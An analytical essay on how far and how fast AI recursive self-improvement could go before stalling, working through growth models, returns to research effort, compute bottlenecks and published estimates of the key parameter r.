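# Strategic consequences of AI self-improvement that stalls after a limited number of doublings

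## What it means for AI self-improvement to stall

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. Many writers call it recursive self-improvement, because each improved system can take over the research and help produce the next. It stalls when a burst of unusually fast progress ends and the pace falls to about what it was before the burst, or lower. AI was already advancing quickly before any such burst, and it may continue at that pace for years after a stall.

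The idea of the loop is sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

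Good's argument that a machine can design a better machine does not establish how much better the new one would be, how long the work would take, or whether the next step would be harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) respond to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if some part of the loop runs into a bottleneck. Vinge (1993), who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, described an early version of such a failure in *Technological Singularity*. He imagined computer hardware levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further gains required. People would own very powerful machines but have no way to improve them further. Vinge thought this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

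*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes today's more concrete version of the loop, which has two parts. Better AI systems enlarge an AI company's effective research workforce, since they work faster and do better research. That workforce then finds improvements that make the next systems better. Some of those improvements are in hardware, meaning more and better chips, and the rest are in software, which here covers every source of AI progress other than more computing hardware: algorithms, data, training methods and the tools built around a model. Software matters most in the near term because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

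Writers therefore focus on the software intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software while hardware stays fixed. They usually take it to start when AI research is fully automated, meaning that AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. Software progress would presumably speed up at that point, by a factor called the initial speed-up. Most of the dispute is about what happens next.

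### Why divergence is not the whole question

Much of the mathematical writing on AI self-improvement asks whether the loop diverges, meaning that AI capability reaches infinity by some finite date in the equations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the standard form, in which capability increases at a rate equal to a constant times capability raised to some power. Growth is exponential if the power is exactly 1, but capability reaches infinity at a finite date if the power is even slightly above 1.

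Hardly anyone expects this to actually happen, and Ord is unsure whether anyone working on the subject does. People in the field expect the equation to stop fitting before the predicted date, just as exponential growth describes a population well until the population runs out of room. Chan and colleagues write that physical and computational limits must eventually end the acceleration, and that how much progress comes first is uncertain. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as different claims. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish an intelligence explosion, in which capability goes to infinity, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to speed up AI progress without growth in any outside input. They add that an acceleration that is self-sustaining at one moment may not continue.

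AI self-improvement almost certainly does not diverge, but knowing that is not very informative. Two hypothetical loops show how little the shape of the curve determines. In one, the first doubling of some specified quantity takes 12 weeks and each later doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, until progress stops after three doublings. In the other, the first doubling takes two weeks and each later one takes a tenth longer than the one before. After about 33 weeks, the accelerating loop has stalled with an eightfold gain, while the slowing loop has completed ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain.

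Ord makes the related point that even a constant speedup could be dangerous. If automation made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of human-paced progress would arrive every year.

A divergence can also be an artifact of the chosen measure. Suppose engineers track the average time a system works between mistakes. If the system stops making mistakes, that average goes to infinity, even though reliability has only reached 100% on one kind of task.

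The useful questions are how many doublings the loop yields before it stalls, which is its stall point, and how quickly they come.

### Diminishing returns, missing inputs and ceilings

People use "stall" for at least three different things, and they have different remedies.

One cause of a stall is a fall in the returns to research effort. Researchers write these returns as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses r for the power in the growth equation, which is a different quantity.) Under full automation, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce, so progress speeds up only if r is above 1. If r is one half, each doubling needs four times the effort of the one before, so it takes longer even with twice the workforce. If r is 2, the next doubling needs only about 1.4 times the effort, so it takes less time. If r is exactly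 1, the effort needed and the workforce both double, and the pace stays the same.

In the favourable case, research was still getting harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that each further improvement can require more work even while progress speeds up in calendar time. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not prove a stall. Even r below 1 means only that the pace is falling, and it may take a long time to return to its level before the burst. If AI had been doubling every 16 weeks before the burst, the fading loop described above would take 22 doublings, or nearly three years, to slow to that pace.

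Self-improvement can also stall in a different way, when research runs short of an input other than thinking. Cunningham and colleagues list the inputs that could run short: human labour for the tasks that AI cannot do, data, computing power to train models, computing power to run the AI researchers, and experimental compute (the computing power researchers use to test ideas). If thinking cannot substitute for the scarce input, more thinking soon adds very little to progress.

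Their model of a "growth spurt" shows how abruptly this can happen. If a training process has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that step's computing needs would only halve the total. The burst ends after a single doubling and can't resume until AI begins to help with the other step. It is unsettled whether experimental compute is a bottleneck of this kind. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls this the empirical crux of the debate, because estimates from the same data support opposite conclusions under different assumptions.

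Time can also be the scarce input. Ord defines generation time as the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor. Doubling time depends on both the generation time and the size of the gain, so a loop that takes one second and doubles its output has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. By itself, a minimum generation time only limits how much growth can accelerate, though it is often mistaken for a stall. If each generation still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes steadily exponential, possibly at a much faster rate than before.

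Improvement can also stall at a ceiling, the level beyond which software cannot improve on given hardware. No program could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, for example. Some ceilings are close. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. A kernel that already reaches 50% of the possible efficiency can double only once more. Ord lists higher ceilings, including the best that any neural network could do, the limits of the available training data, and the limits of intelligence itself. Ord also allows that improvement may stop before any of these, because of some limitation in the AI that started it. Nothing in the mathematics requires an intelligence explosion to reach the limits of intelligence, though Good's phrase suggests that it would.

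A distant ceiling can slow progress long before anyone reaches it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, is the most detailed attempt to quantify such a burst. In their model, r shrinks by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. A loop that starts with r at 2 therefore stops accelerating after half the doublings to the ceiling and slows from there. Davidson and Houlden say the real decline could come much earlier or much later.

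These stalls would look alike from outside for a while, because progress slows in each, but they differ in what would speed it up again. If the loop stalled because it lacked the compute to run enough experiments, new chips would restart it. If software has reached a ceiling, new chips still help, but further work on software does not. If r has simply dropped below 1, research continues to produce gains, but each takes more effort than the last.

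### Doublings of what?

A count of doublings is meaningful only if we know what is doubling. The most common measure is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a better algorithm lets a company train the same model on half as many chips, the company's effective compute has doubled even though it has no additional chips.

Forethought puts recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year, counting both hardware and software, and defines one year of AI progress as a tenfold increase. Each such year is about 3.3 doublings. Three years of AI progress is a thousandfold gain, or about 10 doublings, and six years is a millionfold gain.

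Tenfold is a round number and probably low. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect put growth in training compute at four to five times a year. Their figures for annual growth in software efficiency are 1.5 times for the initial training of small models, 2.5 times at the scale of the largest models, and ten times for all software improvements together. Without the small-model figure, compute and software growth multiply to between 10 and 50 times a year, or roughly 3.3 to 5.6 doublings. The tenfold convention is worth keeping because it simplifies the arithmetic, but an actual year of progress could include two more doublings than the convention assumes.

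Forethought's simulations use another unit, the labour-unit doubling, which is a software gain as useful for AI research as running twice as many copies of the AI. This requires converting gains in speed and quality of thought into an equivalent number of copies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three months because more efficient training yields a more capable model, and they judge one doubling of training efficiency to be worth about two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

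Measured in these units, software doubles four times a year. Davidson and Houlden also assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and hardware the other half. If hardware is fixed, software must supply all the progress, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress at the usual rate, or 24 doublings.

The same advance is therefore 10 doublings in one unit or 24 in the other, so a forecast of "ten doublings" means three years of progress in the first unit and 15 months in the second. The conventions also don't agree exactly. At one doubling of training efficiency every six months, those six years of software progress come to 12 doublings, which should equal the 10 that effective compute gives. The inputs are rough enough that a gap of two doesn't matter, but a gap of 14 does. From here on, "doubling" means a doubling of effective compute unless the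 text says otherwise.

Neither unit measures what an AI system can do. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how best to weigh gains in efficiency against gains in capability. Cunningham and colleagues consider a feedback loop in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms but its usefulness in the wider economy lags behind. Ten doublings could bring large gains in mathematics or programming and much smaller ones in work where nobody can quickly check the answer.

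### Four stall points

Four values are enough to compare an early stall with a late one.

| Doublings of effective compute | Total gain | Years of AI progress | The same gain in labour-unit doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 | Tenfold | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | Thousandfold | 3 | 24 |
| 20 | Millionfold | 6 | 48 |
| 33 or more | Ten-billionfold or more | 10 or more | 80 or more |

These four markers are for reasoning about consequences. They have no assigned probabilities and are not necessarily equally likely. For scale, Forethought notes that three years separated GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2019, from ChatGPT.

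The count of doublings starts with the burst, which in Forethought's main model begins at full automation. Davidson and Houlden warn that weaker AI systems may have used up many of the easiest improvements by then, which would leave fewer doublings for the burst. They also hold hardware constant, so any chips that arrive during the burst add to the total.

The table also doesn't specify how fast the doublings happen. At the old pace, ten doublings take three years, so there is no real burst. With an initial speed-up of eight, Forethought's middle guess, a labour-unit doubling takes about 11 days instead of three months. If the pace then stayed constant, the 24 such doublings that make up three years of AI progress would take nine months.

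## What growth models say about stalling

A self-improvement loop is unlikely to keep a constant pace, though assuming one simplifies the arithmetic. Each improvement makes the AI researchers more productive but leaves fewer easy improvements to find, and the two effects would cancel out only by luck. Growth models are the standard way to work out which effect is stronger.

Economists built these growth models to explain how research turns into technology. The version most people use for AI goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applied it to fully automated AI research and argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

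### The law of motion

Let S be the level of software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Software then improves at the rate

dS/dt = a × E^λ × S^(1−β)

where a is a constant that sets the time scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put it lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant effort, software improves by the same percentage every year if β is 0. If β is 1, it improves by the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

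Under full automation, E is proportional to S, because doubling the software doubles the workforce that the same chips can run. Chan and colleagues note that this is straightforward when better software reduces the computing power each AI researcher needs, since halving it lets the company run twice as many. It is less clear when better training makes researchers smarter rather than more numerous. They still assume proportionality in that case, but call the assumption potentially questionable.

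Putting a multiple of S in place of E combines the two powers of S:

dS/dt = c × S^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Since r is λ divided by β, progress speeds up when r is above 1.

This is the same r that counts doublings of software per doubling of research effort. Software can grow at a steady rate only if rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, which requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of software. Over a period of steady growth, software therefore grows λ/β times as fast as effort, so researchers can estimate r from the two historical growth rates without knowing λ or β. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological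 singularity* explains that, in the conventional model, algorithms having improved faster than research inputs have grown is a sign of a coming explosion.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. This crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β, but the two values otherwise differ. For example, if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 0.6 and Ord's r is 0.8.

### How long each doubling takes

Davidson and Houlden add experimental compute to this model. In their version, research input is labour^α × compute^(1−α), where α is the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than running experiments. With compute fixed, doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, where p = λα. Their middle guesses are 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, which makes p 0.3. With these values, doubling the number of AI researchers overnight would speed up progress by only 23%.

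Now p plays the part that λ played before, so r is p/β, and β is p/r. Each doubling of software multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−p). Substituting for β gives their rule:

next doubling time = 2^(p(1/r − 1)) × last doubling time

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, and p controls how sharply the pace changes. With p at 0.3 and r at 2.5, software has to double between five and six times before the pace doubles. At the same p, each doubling would take at least 81% as long as the one before, however large r is.

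The formula for research input makes the strong assumption that each doubling of the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by the same 23%, however many of them share the same experimental compute. If experiments are a hard bottleneck, each further doubling helps less and the self-improvement loop stalls sooner.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a variant in which the company has to retrain its models from scratch, and their results barely changed. As progress speeds up, training runs must get shorter, which uses up some of the software gains. If the pace of progress would otherwise have doubled with every five software doublings, it now takes six. The effect also works in reverse, because training runs can get longer as progress slows.

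### Three worked examples

Suppose first that r stays at 0.6, p is 0.3, and full automation brings an eightfold initial speed-up. The first labour-unit doubling then takes about 11 days. The exponent in the rule is 0.3 × (1/0.6 − 1) = 0.2, so each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. The twelfth doubling ends after 10.8 months and the thirteenth after 12.8. There are about 13 doublings in the first year and about four in the second, compared with four a year before automation.

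This loop fizzles, but it still produces more than a year and a half of AI progress in its first year. Software progress returns to its old pace after 15 labour-unit doublings, or roughly six doublings of effective compute, about 18 months in. If hardware really is frozen, AI progress as a whole returns to its old pace sooner, after ten labour-unit doublings, or seven and a half months, because software also has to make up for the half of progress that hardware used to supply.

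Chan and colleagues work through a loop with r above 1. They average historical estimates from three fields of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume no initial speed-up, so the first doubling of training efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does today. The ninth takes about 16 days, and all nine take about 17 months.

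If the same rule held forever, the infinite series of doublings would end after 19 months, and all the doublings after the ninth would together take less than two months. The stall point in this loop therefore largely determines the total gain but hardly affects when the burst ends. A loop that stalled after ten doublings would do so in month 18 with a thousandfold gain, while one that stalled after 20 would have a millionfold gain about five weeks later.

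The speed, however, depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40. This means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas the usual theory caps λ at 1. Forecasts with the same r can still differ by years in timing. Keeping r at 1.39 but using Forethought's p of 0.3 lengthens the first nine doublings from 17 months to 32, and the infinite series from 19 months to 80.

In Davidson and Houlden's full model, unlike in either loop, there is a ceiling, and r falls steadily to zero as AI approaches it. If r starts at 1.2, their middle estimate, it falls to 1 one sixth of the way to the ceiling, and acceleration ends there. If the ceiling is 88 labour-unit doublings away, which equals 11 years of AI progress and is the middle of their range, acceleration ends after about 15 doublings. That point comes less than five months into the burst, when the pace is only a third higher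 than at the start.

The burst lasts much longer than the acceleration. After 28 doublings, software is still improving at about eight times its old pace. It slows to its pre-burst pace after about 49 doublings, which take more than two years, and by then it is only a little over halfway to the ceiling. Someone who declared a stall when progress stopped accelerating would miss more than two thirds of the gain.

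The table shows how long each of these loops would take to reach the four stall points. The loops with r at 0.6 and 1.2 include the eightfold initial speed-up, but Chan and colleagues' loop does not.

| Gain in effective compute | r stays at 0.6 | r stays at 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | r falls from 1.2 to zero at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold (about 3 doublings) | 5 months | 11 months | 3 months |
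| Thousandfold (10 doublings) | 5½ years | 18 months | 7 months |
| Millionfold (20 doublings) | Over 160 years | 19 months | 26 months |
| Ten-billionfold (33 doublings) | Over 13,000 years | 19 months | Effectively never |

### Generation time and the phases of an explosion

The equations so far describe smooth growth, but real AI development comes in steps, since a company has to finish an improved system before that system can help with the next one. Ord reworks the equations to include these steps. Capability then reaches infinity by a finite date only if the improvement loop repeats infinitely many times before that date and the gains add up without limit.

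The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. The total is finite only because the times shrink so quickly. If the doublings took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total would grow without limit, and there would be no final date.

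Any minimum generation time rules out a vertical asymptote. If a round of self-improvement always takes at least a week, a year holds at most 52 rounds, and 52 finite gains add up to a finite gain, however large each one is. Ord finds that the size of the gains hardly matters to whether an asymptote occurs, because even tiny, shrinking gains can produce one if the rounds get short fast enough.

Growth can be far faster than exponential even if there is a minimum generation time. Ord considers this the normal case for an explosion, since a growing gain per generation is much easier to imagine than a generation time of zero. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the standard equation, this acceleration would point to an asymptote, a date at which capability becomes infinite. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month,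 capability would stay finite at every date.

Chan and colleagues' loop shows where the smooth equation has to fail. After nine doublings, the equation fits all remaining progress into less than two months, which is less time than a single large training run can take today. To keep up with the equation, companies would have to shorten their training runs drastically or keep improving one model without retraining it. If they could do neither, progress would fall behind the equation at about the tenth doubling, though it might still be very fast.

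Different parts of AI development have very different generation times. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, improving the initial training process takes months, and redesigning the tools around a model takes seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each covers only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher.

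Ord therefore sketches an explosion in four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. Automation then shortens the generation time, and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, now at the speed of machine research. Finally, improvements run short and capability levels off. There could be many doublings between the end of acceleration in the third phase and the stall in the fourth.

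The height of the plateau depends on which limit stops the self-improvement loop. Ord lists the limits of neural networks, training data and intelligence itself, as well as the best possible silicon chip and the most intelligence that a given stock of matter and energy can support. People could raise some of these limits, for example by inventing a different kind of chip, but not others. Improvement could also stop well below any optimum because the system's own size or complexity hinders further progress. Two intelligence explosions that started from different AI systems might therefore end at quite different levels.

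Some limits cap how fast capability grows instead of how high it can go. Growth becomes linear if the cap is on the amount gained per year, and exponential if it is on the percentage gained per year. Capability keeps rising in both cases, but under linear growth each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress measured in doublings eventually stalls.

### Adding up feedback loops

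The standard model has one route from better AI to faster research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for many, and measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop to find its strength, then add up the strengths of all the loops. Progress accelerates without outside help if the total is above 1.

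The standard model is a simple case with two loops. One is the direct effect of existing software on further discoveries, with strength 1−β. The other runs through AI labour and has strength λ, or p once the model includes experimental compute. The two strengths sum to 1.05 with Forethought's middle values (0.75 plus 0.3) and to 1.39 with Chan and colleagues' values (−0.01 plus 1.40). Neither sum leaves much room for error above the threshold of 1. Forethought's would fall to the threshold if the link through AI labour were a sixth weaker, and Chan and colleagues' would if it were 28% weaker. Cunningham and colleagues' own rough calibration puts today's loop below the threshold, with a 9% gain in research productivity per unit of capability where 15% is needed.

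These strengths can change as AI improves, which produces the temporary growth spurts. In the earlier training example, AI can improve only one of two equally costly steps. At first, a 1% gain in that step's efficiency raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once the step is four times as efficient, it accounts for only a fifth of the remaining cost, so another 1% gain raises overall efficiency by about 0.2%. The loop has lost more than half its strength, even though AI is as good as ever at improving that step.

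By the same arithmetic, the stall point depends on the share of the work that AI cannot improve. If that share is 10% of the original cost, the total gain cannot exceed tenfold, or about three doublings. Ten doublings require the share to be no more than about a thousandth, and 20 doublings no more than about a millionth. After a spurt ended, a company would have strong reason to concentrate on the part that AI had not improved. This makes a series of spurts and pauses at least as plausible as one smooth burst.

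Fixed hardware can cause a similar stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. Once the algorithms need more compute than is available, improving them further adds nothing. New chips would then both supply more computing power and make the unused ideas useful. However, researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large scale only because their computing power kept growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for other kinds.

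Revenue from more capable AI can also pay for more chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study such links in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* Cunningham and colleagues describe the method as starting with a table that shows how much a 1% rise in each input, such as software or computing power, raises the rate at which every input accumulates. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system reinforces itself, is above 1.

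In a made-up example, software and hardware each affect their own growth with a strength of 0.6 and each other's with a strength of 0.5. Either one alone would fade, but the linked system's largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so together they accelerate. Chan and colleagues' main finding is that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

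The eigenvalue does not include the years it takes to build a chip factory, so software progress could stall within months and the combined loop could take over only years later.

### Partly automated and sequential research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces the strong assumption of full automation with a model in which humans always keep some research tasks, though their share can shrink towards zero. AI progress in this model consists of capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing power delivers on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

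If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do limit research. With Tadepalli's middle value for how easily one task substitutes for another, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise research capacity only about sixfold. At 90% of tasks the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

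Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from published evidence, and 49% of the runs met both conditions. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of runs. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The test concerns the limit in which technology improves forever, so a run that passes could still describe a loop that stalls after five doublings. The model also leaves out experimental compute and treats an AI with better judgement than any human as merely more efficient.

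In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), Philip Trammell questions a different assumption in the law of motion: that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. He instead limits how much research can happen in parallel. Epoch AI explains that this adds a parameter to the conventional model, so the test based on historical growth rates is no longer enough.

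If extra AI researchers eventually contribute nothing, research effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. Under the law of motion, each doubling then takes 2^β times as long as the last, which is 19% longer at Forethought's middle value of β and twice as long at Chan and colleagues' value.

Faster thinking would help, since an AI that works twice as fast finishes a fixed sequence of steps in half the time. Forethought estimates that having 30 times as many AI researchers would speed up software progress 2.8 times, while making each researcher think 30 times as fast would speed it up 5.5 times. But chip speed limits how fast an AI can think, and experiments still take time.

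### The stall point is mostly an assumption

If r is constant, the standard model does not produce a late stall. A loop with r below 1 starts slowing immediately, and one with r above 1 never slows. To produce a burst that accelerates and later stalls, a modeler has to add a ceiling, a falling r, or an input that runs short. The number of doublings before the stall then depends mainly on what the modeler added.

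If Forethought's loop starts with r at 1.2 and a ceiling 88 labour-unit doublings away, and r falls in a straight line, the loop stalls after about 49 doublings and more than two years. If r instead stayed at 1.2 until the ceiling, the loop would complete all 88 doublings in ten and a half months. Measurements made at the start of the burst could not distinguish these cases. Ord makes the more general point that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

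Economists have also tested the equations only on growth of a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve double-digit rates or higher, as Chan and colleagues note. Davidson and Houlden extrapolate smooth trends without modelling how AI would improve software, so they would miss both a new kind of AI that restarted progress and a sudden end to the gains from current methods.

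The models are useful for finding out which disagreements matter. Values of r just above and just below 1 give similar results for a long time, although much of the debate is about whether r is above 1. With p at 0.3, ten labour-unit doublings take 9.4 times as long as the first one if r is 1.07, and 10.7 times as long if r is 0.93. The initial speed-up makes far more difference over those ten doublings. Forethought's range for it is 2 to 32, so they could take more than a year or less than a month.

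## Estimates from past research: returns to effort and the need for compute

Changing r from 1.07 to 0.93 hardly affects the first ten doublings, but published estimates of r run from about 0.3 to above 3, and differences that large matter a great deal. The table applies the growth model's rule for doubling times to loops in which r is constant and below 1. It assumes that hardware is frozen, p is 0.3 and the initial speed-up is eightfold. A loop counts as stalled when overall AI progress has slowed to its pace before the speed-up.

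| r | Doublings of effective compute before the stall | The same gain in labour-unit doublings | Time to the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 5 months |
| 0.6 | 4 | 10 | 7½ months |
| 0.8 | 11 | 27 | 21 months |
| 0.9 | 25 | 60 | 4 years |

A loop with r = 0.5 yields less than a year of AI progress before it stalls, while one with r = 0.8 yields more than three years. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of r that is accurate to within a few tenths, and no existing estimate is that accurate.

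### How researchers estimate r

The growth model implies that r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if the number of researchers in a field doubles every two years and the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every year, then software doubles twice for each doubling of effort, so r is 2.

The ratio is far lower in most of the economy. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, made estimates of this kind famous. It found that fields such as farming, drug development and computer hardware need ever more research to maintain the same rate of progress. For the United States economy as a whole, it estimated r at about 0.32, which means that productivity doubles only when research effort grows almost ninefold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns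 to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* repeated the calculation and got 0.25, or a sixteenfold increase in effort for each doubling.

Computer hardware also needs more and more researchers to keep improving, but its returns are unusually high. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r of about 7 for hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they suspect both are somewhat too high. These estimates count spending on equipment as well as on people. A self-improvement loop on fixed hardware can add only thinking, so the relevant r is lower, as Chan and colleagues point out.

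For software, the best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record the tests they run on proposed changes. In 2024 Epoch AI used the number of tests as a measure of research effort and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1.

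For four other fields, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which it compared with growth in the number of authors publishing relevant work. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates as 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. Epoch gave more weight to chess than to any of these because a single average growth rate can't show whether the model fits.

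Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. It is the only one of the three whose interval lies entirely above 1. The other two intervals have lower bounds of 0.7 and 0.4.

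Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these numbers. Counting papers on language misses ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and came from work on images. They also had to assume, on weak evidence, that software improved at a constant rate.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure of effort, the growth of OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They guess that compute makes up two thirds of research spending, which implies that total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency roughly tripled each year, so their estimate of r is about 0.96.

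Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same result. They assume that efficiency, staff and chips all triple every year, which makes r exactly 1. But this result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. With the same growth in inputs, r would be 2.1 using one estimate of a tenfold annual gain from all software improvements together, or 0.4 using the 1.5-fold gain for small models. The inputs are also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but no company publishes enough about its spending to show how much this adds to research effort.

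### Davidson and Houlden's adjustments

The middle estimate of 1.2 in Forethought's main model starts from Epoch's 1.4 for image recognition, which describes how fast people improved the training of image classifiers while their computing power kept growing. Davidson and Houlden adjust this figure in five steps to estimate the returns to AI researchers improving AI researchers on fixed hardware.

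| Adjustment | r afterwards | What the size of the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| None (image recognition) | 1.4 | Statistical estimate from limited data |
| Efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Software also improves after the main training run | 4 | Judgement |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Hardware stays at one scale | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times |
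| Easy improvements go before full automation | 1.2 | Assumed ceiling and assumed steady decline |

The first step converts training efficiency into labour units at their rate of two for one. That rate is based on two figures, 1.7 and 2.5, which would give a final r of 1.0 and 1.5 respectively. Ho and Whitfill doubt that anyone can make this conversion yet, because there is so little data on whether making an AI twice as smart is as useful as running two copies of it.

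The second step comes from fine-tuning, better prompts and tools around a model. These methods improve an AI without a new main training run and can make it think faster. Davidson and Houlden limit the increase to 45% because the methods may have steeply diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same.

The case for the third step is that growing computing power let researchers run more experiments of any given size each year, which they couldn't do on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden also see a case for making no cut. The most informative experiments may be about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of compute. If so, growing compute never let researchers run many more of these experiments, and fixed hardware would not be a disadvantage in this respect.

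They settle on reducing r by a quarter, which looks small given that their own model gives experiments half the weight in research. If compute for useful experiments had grown only as fast as the number of researchers, it would have supplied half of past progress, and r should fall by half. With that larger reduction and the other steps unchanged, the final value falls from 1.2 to 0.8.

For the fourth step, Davidson and Houlden use Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). As researchers get more compute, they find methods that work only at scales nobody could try before, and each new scale has its own easy improvements. Hernandez and Brown excluded these gains by holding performance fixed. They measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that it fell 44-fold in seven years, a doubling of efficiency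 every 16 months. Epoch's figure for image recognition is nine months, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16. This may reduce r too much. Hernandez and Brown argue that their 44-fold figure may be a serious underestimate, because efficiency at a task often improves fastest before anyone can do the task at all.

The last step applies the model's steady decline in r to the years before full automation. It puts the ceiling about ten orders of magnitude away, though that distance is largely guesswork. By 2030 software will have covered about three of those ten orders of magnitude, so r falls by 30%.

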